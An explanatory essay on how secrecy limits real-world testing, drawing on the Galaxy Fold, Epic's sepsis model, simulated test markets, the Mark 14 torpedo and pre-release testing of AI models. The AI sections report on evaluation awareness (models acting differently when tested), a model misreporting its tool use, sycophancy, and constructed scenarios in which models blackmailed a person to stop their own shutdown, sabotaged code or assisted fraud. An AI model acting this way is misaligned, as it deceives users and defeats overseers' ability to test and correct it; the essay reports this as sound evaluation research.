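# How confidentiality shortens or replaces real-world testing before deployment

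## How can secrecy reduce testing?

Developers normally test a product before deploying it to customers, soldiers or patients. The most informative test is usually a real-world trial, in which people like the eventual users try the finished product in the conditions where it will be used. Such a trial also exposes the product to outsiders, so a developer who wants to keep it confidential has a reason to shorten the trial or replace it with something that can be done in private. This problem occurs in weapons, medicines, software, consumer electronics and, more recently, AI.

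Samsung's first folding phone, the Galaxy Fold, shows how much the results of robot testing and human use can differ. Before the planned launch in April 2019, Samsung's robots folded test devices 200,000 times, which Silicon UK's *Samsung Boss Admits Rushing Galaxy Fold Launch* equated to more than 100 folds a day for five years. When Samsung then sent phones to reviewers, several screens flickered and failed within 48 hours.

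The repair company iFixit made some informed guesses about why the robots' folding test missed these failures. The robots worked in a cleanroom and pressed on the phone's outer plates with even force. People pushed on the screen, each in a different spot, and carried the phone in pockets, where dirt could enter through gaps at the hinge. Three of the broken phones failed after reviewers peeled off a protective layer that looked like the throwaway film on any new device. No review phone had failed from folding alone, so the robots' result may well have been correct, but their test didn't include pocket dust or fingernails. Samsung (2019) postponed the launch on 22 April and reported signs of impact on exposed parts of the hinge and, in one case, foreign substances inside the phone.

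### Kinds of test

Tests differ in realism, independence and duration. American weapons law is unusually explicit about the first two. *10 U.S.C. § 139* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", and a companion section, §4171, rules out any assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation. According to a summary of *Title 10, §4171*, the section also bars a contractor's employees from running the operational tests of a system they worked on. *Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), lists what realism requires: typical operators and maintainers, test articles that match the production version, adequate stand-ins for the enemy, and end-to-end testing.

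Duration matters because some faults need time to appear. Dust accumulates, parts wear, and users drift into habits that nobody planned for.

| Kind of test | What it is | Realism | Independence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | The developer's own staff test the product on the developer's premises or systems | Often laboratory conditions | Low | As long as the developer allows |
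| Simulation | A model of the environment stands in for the environment | Depends on the quality of the model | Depends on who runs it | Short, and can compress years of use |
| Proxy test | Testers measure something they assume will predict performance | Depends on how well the assumption holds | Depends on who runs it | Usually short |
| External evaluation | A person or body outside the developer tests the product and forms its own judgement | Depends on the access the evaluator gets | High, if the evaluator controls method and findings | Often set by the developer |
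| Real-world trial | People like the eventual users try the finished product in its intended conditions | High | Varies, since developers can run trials themselves | Weeks to years |

The categories overlap. Samsung's folding robots were part of an in-house test that simulated a human hand and served as a proxy for durability. Independence also comes in degrees. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from in-house evaluators, to evaluators hired by the developer, to evaluators with no tie to the developer.

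Proxy tests can go wrong without anyone making an error. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, built a model to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is hard to identify as it unfolds. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and treated the time a clinician intervened as the time of onset. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model independently, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that Singh's team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

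### What developers protect

The most familiar kind of secret is the trade secret, commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This makes developers cautious, because a company that gives a prototype to strangers without a contract may lose that protection. In AI, the valuable information includes a model's architecture, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes leaks and reverse engineering of such material as a core concern for the companies.

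Companies may avoid market tests to keep a product secret until launch. Quirk's, a market research magazine, notes that some manufacturers fear a test will tip off competitors, who could start on their own version while the test is still running. *Test Markets*, teaching material from Queensborough Community College, adds that marketers are less inclined to pay for a test if rivals can copy the product quickly.

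Governments protect classified capabilities, such as the range of a missile or the frequencies a radar uses, which an adversary could learn by watching a field test. A security tester's findings are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them to get around a product's defences until the developer ships a fix. Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, check whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and a detailed record of a successful attempt could itself help someone do harm.

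These secrets expire at different times. Launch surprise has no value after the launch, so outsiders can then test the product freely, though too late to help the first buyers. A trade secret can last for decades, and dangerous information may never become safe to publish. Some of these are good reasons to limit a test, but whether they did limit it is a separate question.

### From secrecy to less testing

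Secrecy usually begins by limiting who may know about a product. Those people tend to be the ones who built it, and they know how to hold it, what not to peel off and which button not to press. DJ Koh, who ran Samsung's mobile business, later said the company had not even thought about some of the Galaxy Fold's faults, according to The Next Web's *Samsung CEO admits pushing Galaxy Fold 'before it was ready'* (2019). A wider group of testers helps partly because its members are more varied. *FLARE-AI* makes this case for AI, where possible evaluators outside a company far outnumber its staff and have a broader range of expertise.

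Developers who must keep a product secret have to test it in a simulated setting. In a standard test market, a consumer goods company sells a new product in a few real towns, through its ordinary distributors, before deciding on a national launch. McGraw Hill's *Test Markets*, a supplement to a business research textbook, puts the typical cost at $1 million, sometimes as much as $30 million, and the time to a decision at 12 to 18 months. In the 1970s, global consumer goods manufacturers widely adopted simulated test markets instead. Researchers recruit suitable consumers, show them advertisements, and let them spend play money in a mock shop stocked with the new product and competing ones. They then ask about repeat purchases and use the answers in a computer model to forecast sales. A simulated test costs $50,000 to $150,000, takes six to eight months and reveals little to competitors.

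A mock shop can predict sales well. One supplier says that over 90 percent of its validated forecasts came within 10 percent of actual sales. But a mock shop cannot show whether real retailers will agree to stock the product, and it samples a much narrower range of people than a real-world test does.

Testing a product under realistic conditions can reveal it to people the company wants to keep it from. Advertising in a large city reaches competitors as well as customers, so companies that test in real markets tend to choose fairly isolated towns. Even there, news of a test can spread. In 2002 the restaurant chain Dairy Queen tested irradiated burgers at two Minnesota restaurants and publicized them only inside the restaurants, but the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* ran a story that alerted activists opposed to irradiated food. A company that fears such exposure can run the trial in fewer places,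 remove the features that would attract notice, or cancel the trial.

Some developers let outsiders test a product only when the secrecy is about to end. This is less restrictive than excluding them entirely, but it has some of the same effects, because testers may find faults too late to fix without delaying the release. The Fold's reviewers received their phones shortly before the sale date, and Samsung had to choose between selling a fragile phone and postponing the launch. In AI, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes companies that demand "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also decide who gets access to a model and in what form. An evaluator who needs more time or deeper access therefore has to ask the company under evaluation.

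Test results can also be kept secret. Outsiders then cannot compare them with other results or find flaws in the method, and they have no grounds to demand a better test. Epic released its sepsis model to hospitals in 2018 with a confidential information sheet. In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, Singh objected that without independent evaluation it is hard to know how far to trust such sheets. In their study, quoted in Physician's Weekly (2021), Singh and colleagues criticized an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents".

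Epic had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 for one of its models, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and found a score of 0.65. Confidential figures are not always inflated, though. For another Epic model, which predicts that a patient's condition will deteriorate, the company's figure was 0.80 and the outside figure was 0.79. A hospital without inside access could not have told which of Epic's two reported figures to trust.

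Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems. It scored from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site, although most of its alerts were still false alarms. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

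When AI companies release a new model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and the tests behind the release. Brundage and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these cards often leave out how outside assessors did their work, which makes assessments hard to compare. Outside findings can also disappear after publication. iFixit (2019) took apart a Galaxy Fold obtained through a partner and published an analysis that supported its suspicion about debris. Samsung asked iFixit, through the partner, to remove the analysis. iFixit did not have to comply, but it withdrew the analysis until it could buy a Fold in a shop.

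### Was secrecy the cause?

Developers also run short, narrow, in-house tests when money is tight or the launch date is fixed, so such a test does not by itself show that secrecy was the cause. According to ChannelNews' *Galaxy Fold "Released Before It Was Ready" Says Samsung CEO*, Koh attributed the Fold's rushed release to competition from Huawei and Xiaomi, which were planning folding phones of their own. Samsung had also unveiled the Fold publicly before reviewers received it, so its existence was no secret by then.

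Rivalry is the hardest of these causes to separate from secrecy, because a company with a competitor close behind both hides its product and rushes it. If the company then tests less, secrecy may have contributed a lot or not at all.

A case counts as documented if a record, such as a memo, a contract or a participant's testimony, shows that someone refused, narrowed or delayed a test to prevent disclosure, and if the test would have gone ahead without that concern. It is partial if the record gives secrecy as one reason among several, or shows a general practice without tying it to a particular product. It is only plausible if secrecy and limited testing were both present but nothing on record connects them.

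Secrecy was only part of the reason manufacturers turned to simulated test markets. According to the textbook, they switched because standard tests seemed "more expensive, slower, and less protected". Simulated tests cost a tenth as much, so many manufacturers would probably have switched even with nothing to hide. Their fear of exposure may also have been exaggerated. CBS News, in advice to businesses, says competitors rarely learn enough from a market test to work out a company's plans. But even a mistaken fear can lead a company to cancel a test.

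Restricted access to frontier AI models is also a partial case, at least on general evidence. Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access because of security concerns, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project, and companies have an interest in having their restrictions seen as security measures. The finding also describes the industry as a whole, so a claim about any single model needs evidence about that model.

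The Epic case is a plausible but unproven example of secrecy reducing testing. The company kept its performance figures confidential, but the published accounts don't show that it blocked an outside study, and the weakness lay in its definition of sepsis. The Fold is also unproven, and only weakly plausible.

The check can err in both directions. A memo recording that a test was refused on grounds of secrecy may itself be secret, so the most closed projects leave the least evidence and tend to get too low a grade. But a developer who expects a bad result can use confidentiality as a respectable excuse, and the record will then contain the wrong reason. The second question is meant to catch such excuses, and it is usually the harder one to answer because it concerns a test that nobody ran.

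## What do in-house tests and simulations miss?

It is often possible to work out what kind of fault a smaller, more private test would miss, even when no larger trial took place to compare it with. The two most important errors are running too few trials for a rare fault to appear and leaving out the conditions that cause the fault.

### Too few trials

Suppose a fault has the same small probability, p, of appearing in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without the fault is then (1 − p)^n. After a run with no failures, statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as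 high as about 1 in 333.

A small in-house test can miss a fault that many users will later encounter. Say a phone has a fault that appears once in 2,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using the phone for a day. If the maker lends the phone to 50 employees for 20 days, that makes 1,000 user-days. The chance that the fault appears is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 39 percent, so the maker will probably miss it. With 1,000 people over the same 20 days, the trial covers 20,000 user-days, and the chance of missing the fault falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the maker skips the larger trial and sells a million phones, the fault will appear about 500 times a day.

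Real staff tests are usually weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because the trials are seldom independent. Fifty employees who all learned to handle the phone from the same engineers will make a narrower range of mistakes than fifty strangers. The length of each person's use matters too. A test in which 20,000 people use the phone for one day each also totals 20,000 user-days, but it would miss a hinge that wears out in the third month.

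### The wrong conditions

A test reveals only how a product fails under the test's conditions, no matter how many trials are run. Suppose dust gets into a phone's hinge on 1 percent of user-days and breaks the phone on a tenth of those days. Dust then breaks the phone about once in 1,000 user-days. A cleanroom like Samsung's has no dust, so this failure would never occur there, even if robots folded the phone a billion times.

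A secretive developer that has run too few trials can run more in private by buying more robots or assigning more staff. Missing test conditions are harder to fix, because the developer has to think of a condition before adding it to the test. A few dozen outside users may expose more of these conditions than thousands of extra laboratory runs.

### Checking a simulation against the field

A simulation can run millions of trials cheaply, which largely solves the problem of having too few. But it tests only the conditions its builders put in. To check its accuracy, engineers simulate a situation for which they already have real-world results, without adjusting the model to fit them, and compare the simulated results with the real ones.

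If a simulation of a car's brakes matches track tests on dry and wet roads at 40, 80 and 120 kilometres an hour, engineers can reasonably trust it at 100 on those roads. They have much less reason to trust it on ice, where the tyres grip differently and it hasn't been compared with track tests. The simulation will still produce a stopping distance for ice that looks as precise as the others.

Secrecy makes simulations harder to validate, because validation requires field data. A developer who simulates a product to avoid a field trial has to use field data from an older product instead. This works as long as the two are similar, but developers often have little reason to hide a product that closely resembles its predecessor.

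### When an AI model recognises a test

A phone's hinge works the same way whether a tester or a customer folds it, but a language model may recognise signs of a test and respond differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If it changes what the model does, the test does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, and repeating the test does not fix the problem.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. It showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. The real conversations came from public collections,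 so the scores might differ on a company's private traffic.

Many of the tests that developers use are easy for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether its own conversations were tests. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those with real users. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

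A model that recognises a test may still behave as it always does, and experimental results differ on how often that happens. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, published in 2025, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with test awareness and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening it. Weakening it in a model called Qwen3 raised the share of realistic harmful tasks that the model carried out from 20 to 42 percent, so an ordinary safety test might have made Qwen3 look safer than it was. In another model, QwQ, strengthening the pattern raised harmful compliance from 36 to 56 percent, perhaps because the model took the task for an exercise in which nobody would get hurt. Test awareness can therefore also make a model look less safe than it is.

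Other researchers studied what models write about being tested, and found much smaller effects on behaviour. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some remark there that they may be in a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted such a remark a third of the way through the reasoning of eight open-weight models (which anyone can download), and the answers hardly changed on tests of safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion.

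These findings are compatible if a model's remark about being tested accompanies its change in behaviour but doesn't cause it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints, a kind of annotation, more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The main model still used type hints more in tests, by 7 percent, and a smaller model did so by 65 percent. Because the researchers had trained this behaviour in, the experiment shows only that it can persist without any detectable mention of testing.

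*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models without any such training. A simple detector applied to the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's written outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which ones did. The study also found that interfering too strongly with a model's internal activity can degrade the model generally (one model returned empty responses), so the Qwen3 and QwQ results call for some caution.

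An evaluator who sees only what a model writes therefore cannot rule out evaluation awareness. Frequent signs of awareness are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test less artificial by building it from real use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and AI graders count the instances of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's conversations with users to check how well the test predicted its behaviour.

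Replaying users' conversations should appeal to a developer that wants to keep a new model secret, since users supply the test conditions without seeing the model. It also removes most of the obvious clues that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as its rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

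Replay also did well at predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, got 7. But a developer learns which rates changed that much only after the release. Over all 27 comparisons, replay got 20 right and the existing test got 16. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

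The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To trace such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the kind of conversations were the same, any large difference from the real rates had to come from the replay system. They concluded that a perfectly faithful system would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. This is an ordinary check against real-world data, and OpenAI could do it only because GPT-5.4 was already in use.

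The evidence that replay works before a release is weaker than the headline figures, which come from forecasts registered after the release. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first forecasts did not beat the troublesome prompts by a statistically significant margin. The team disclosed all of this, and improving a method before seeing the outcomes is legitimate.

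Replay has trouble with rare faults because, as the 3/n rule reflects, a sample may not contain any. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. If it does appear, a person or program still has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. For a sample of about 700,000 replies, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 233,000. Because they required ten appearances and allowed for several new kinds at once, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000.

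Each replay of an old conversation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would have responded to the new model. The old conversations do not include the requests people will make once a model can do something its predecessor could not. The researchers warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

Replay is hardest for agents, which are models that use tools to edit files, run programs or visit websites. An unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model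 the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. The experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, so it had the narrow range of users typical of in-house testing.

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's recent conversations can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. With WildChat, outsiders could also tell which of two models behaved better 64 percent of the time. This makes it useful for rough comparisons, but its conversations came from ChatGPT users, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

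### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year before the replay results, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after its tests failed to flag a problem. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

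OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests before the launch, which run a model on prepared material, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of real users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers on the staff, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

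OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users or more realistic conditions might not have helped, because the A/B test already had real users in real conditions. But like Epic's billing-based definition of sepsis, its measures were convenient substitutes for what mattered. The test relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. The update had also added the thumb ratings to the model's training, so the company was in effect testing whether users approved of a model trained partly to win their approval. OpenAI thinks adding these ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

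Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that secrecy limited the testing. But the episode shows that a real-world trial can fail too, and that a few attentive users can notice problems that don't show up in the statistics. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before the launch.

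### The case for constructed scenarios

A constructed test can be more useful than a realistic one when the situation being tested is rare. If a dangerous situation arises in one conversation in 10 million, a developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. A tester who constructs the situation can present it a thousand times in an afternoon.

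Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar argument in 2025, when it and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models. Both companies relaxed safeguards around the models and tested them in difficult, often unlikely situations. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic wanted to find the most concerning things a model might try if it had the opportunity, however rare. Anthropic said such tests could catch behaviour "less likely to appear in ordinary pre-deployment testing with real users". Models from both companies sometimes validated harmful decisions by simulated users, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were willing to help with serious misuse, including developing biological weapons.

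Constructed scenarios have also exposed behaviour that hardly any customer would trigger by accident. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated situations where a harmful act would serve the model's goal. Some models resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. In one case, a model threatened to reveal a person's extramarital affair unless that person cancelled the model's shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports further cases in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A developer could have found such behaviour before the public did, without showing an unreleased model to any customer.

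These tests don't measure how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI says the error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. Models also remark on being tested most often in constructed scenarios. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 27 percent of scenarios designed to tempt it into scheming, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

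This makes it hard to interpret a test that finds no misbehaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research in constructed scenarios and found no sabotage. It called this encouraging, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this. A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, although a model may also misbehave because it recognises that the situation is fake.

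Williams and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. A developer could replay more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correct the estimate for this oversampling. This would make rare failures easier to find and still give a realistic rate, but only for situations that have already come up in a conversation.

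## What happened when weapons were developed in secret?

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines carried the Mark 14, a torpedo that the Navy had never fired in its finished form at a real target. Both the torpedo and its secret trigger, the Mark 6 exploder, were faulty, and the Navy took 21 months of war to fix them, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). Historians have since studied the declassified records, and it is now fairly clear which faults secrecy helped to hide.

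### Two shots in 1926

Warships of the 1920s had armoured sides, often with an outer hull to absorb a torpedo's blast, but weak undersides. An explosion a few feet below the keel could break a ship in two. In 1922 the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, told its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, to develop a trigger that would detonate a torpedo beneath a ship. The resulting Mark 6 responded to the change in the earth's magnetic field close to a steel hull. It also had a contact trigger in case the torpedo struck the ship's side.

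Newport tried the new exploder on an old submarine, the L-8, in May 1926. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History says the first torpedo passed under the target without exploding and the second broke it in two. Rowland and Boyd's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, reports only a success, on the first shot. But The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* describes official photographs of both shots, so Blazich's version is probably right.

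One success in two shots is almost no evidence of reliability. If r is the chance that a shot works, the chance of at least one success in two shots is 1 − (1 − r)². The lower limit of the usual 95 percent interval is the r that makes this chance 2.5 percent, which is 1 − √0.975, or about 1.3 percent. The same calculation for failures gives an upper limit of √0.975, or about 98.7 percent. So the test could not distinguish an exploder that worked about once in 80 shots from one that failed about once in 80.

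Newport also used the older Mark 10 torpedo for the two shots rather than the Mark 14, which did not exist yet. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, the station received the job of designing the Mark 14 in 1930.

The Navy made no further destructive test of the exploder before the war. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that Newport instead fired torpedoes with practice warheads, in which an upward-pointing camera replaced the magnetic sensor. Testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship. This was a poor proxy test because it measured the torpedo's aim and left out the exploder. Newport did test the exploder in the laboratory and on its range, but mostly at a single magnetic latitude, although a ship's magnetic field varies with its distance from the equator.

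### What crews were not told

The Bureau feared that an enemy that heard of the exploder would redesign its hulls or find another countermeasure, so it hid the device from almost everyone, including its own fleet. Rowland and Boyd write that the crews did not know the exploder, called the Mark 6, existed. The crews received a dummy called the Mark 5, identical except that it lacked the magnetic feature. At Newport, a small group assembled and tested the real exploder in seclusion, and even the men who worked on it had only a vague idea of the project.

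In 1939, when the exploder had been in development for 17 years, Newport reported that exploders were going off early and that it could not explain why. The Bureau sent an outside physicist, who spent about a week there with assistants, found four causes, and reported that the station's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but these were also inadequate.

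The Bureau relaxed its policy only in the summer of 1941, when it began to train selected officers and issue a limited number of exploders. By then, the fleet had no time to try the device and complain about it before the war.

### Three faults, each hiding the next

The Mark 14's first fault was in its depth control, not its exploder. The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew set it. A water-pressure sensor controlled the depth, and Newport's designers had moved it towards the tail, where the pressure on a moving torpedo did not match its true depth. The instrument that recorded depth during tests was also badly placed and had the same error as the control it was meant to check, so their readings matched. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a second check, but when the nets showed a different depth from the recorder, it trusted the recorder. Practice warheads were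 also lighter than real ones, and the difference grew as the Bureau kept adding explosive to the real ones.

The fleet was unlikely to notice that its torpedoes ran too deep, because crews set practice shots to pass beneath the target to avoid wrecking the torpedo, and nobody measured how far beneath. The one good warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed to work properly. Many came up with mud on their heads after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

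Once the war began, captains reported missing with shots that should have hit. In 45 attacks during the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships, according to Matthews. The team that the Bureau sent to Pearl Harbor blamed the crews and did no test firings.

Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* describes how Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in Australia in 1942, used a fishing net to show that torpedoes were running too deep. In June a submarine fired three torpedoes, weighted to match live ones, through a net strung across a bay. Two set to run at 10 feet went through it at 25 and 18 feet, and one set to run at the surface went through at 11. The Bureau objected to the method, so Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. On 1 August the Navy told its crews about the ten-foot error,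 which they could correct by setting the torpedoes ten feet shallower. By the time of Lockwood's test, the Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes.

Once torpedoes ran at the correct depth, more of them exploded too early. Many had previously run so far below their targets that the magnetic trigger could not be expected to work. Now they entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, some distance from the hull. That field spreads out more widely near the equator, and torpedoes could explode 50 feet short. Through a periscope, this looked much like a hit. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from less than 900 yards. Its crew heard seven explosions, but all were premature and did only minor damage.

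Crews thought that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 percent. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic trigger. Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's design and had by then succeeded Lockwood in Australia, kept using it there until 1944.

This left only the contact trigger, which failed most often when a torpedo struck a hull squarely, as a perfect shot would. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so the impact squeezed the pin's guides, and the friction stopped the pin from striking hard enough. Newport had noticed the problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until the Navy made its torpedoes faster.

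On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* met Japan's largest oil tanker, sailing without an escort. The submarine's first six torpedoes, fired from long range and at poor angles, stopped the ship. The captain then moved to 875 yards, lined up to hit the tanker at a right angle, and fired nine more, one or two at a time, but none exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

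Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii until one failed, and his officers took the dud apart. They also dropped warheads filled with concrete from a crane onto a steel plate, and 7 of 10 failed when they landed squarely. When they tilted the plate to imitate a glancing hit, every one worked. A lighter firing pin solved the problem, and the first submarine with modified pins left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943.

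Each fault hid the next, so one realistic trial before the war would not have been enough. Testers would have had to correct the depth, fire again, correct the magnetic trigger, and fire again. But in peacetime they could have done this on a range in a few months.

### Secrecy, money and a confident bureau

Secrecy cannot explain the depth fault, because the depth control was not secret and the older Mark 10 and the destroyers' Mark 15 also ran deep. Secrecy probably explains little of the contact fault either. If the dummy Mark 5 was identical apart from the magnetic feature, crews had the contact trigger on board for years. They never tested it against a steel hull because that would have destroyed the torpedo and damaged the target.

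Money is a better explanation for both. Newport had about $50,000 a year to develop three new torpedoes, and each Mark 14 cost more than $10,000. The Navy also had so few of them that it was afraid of using them up. Cox attributes the lack of live tests to cost, low production and the Bureau's limited budget, and doesn't mention secrecy as a cause.

The magnetic trigger, by contrast, is a documented case of secrecy preventing a real-world trial. Crews were already firing practice torpedoes under ships, the situation the Mark 6 was built for, but the Bureau withheld the exploder from the fleet to prevent disclosure. Rowland and Boyd point out that these exercises would have provided a large number of tests if the fleet had had the device. The tests would have been cheap, since the crews were firing and recovering the torpedoes anyway. The budget is also a weaker excuse here, because the Bureau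 shielded the exploder project from some of the cuts that other torpedo work suffered.

And the secret was worth less than the Bureau supposed. Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders of their own before the war.

Secrecy also slowed the repairs, because the exploder remained so highly classified that the men who maintained it barely knew it. But the Bureau's faith in its own work probably caused more delay. Some of that faith rested on evidence from the fleet itself. A mid-1943 report from Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, though Rowland and Boyd consider the figure false. Admiral William Blandy, who became the Bureau's chief in 1941, rebuked Newport, writing that even with peacetime funds much of the wartime testing "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had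 passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

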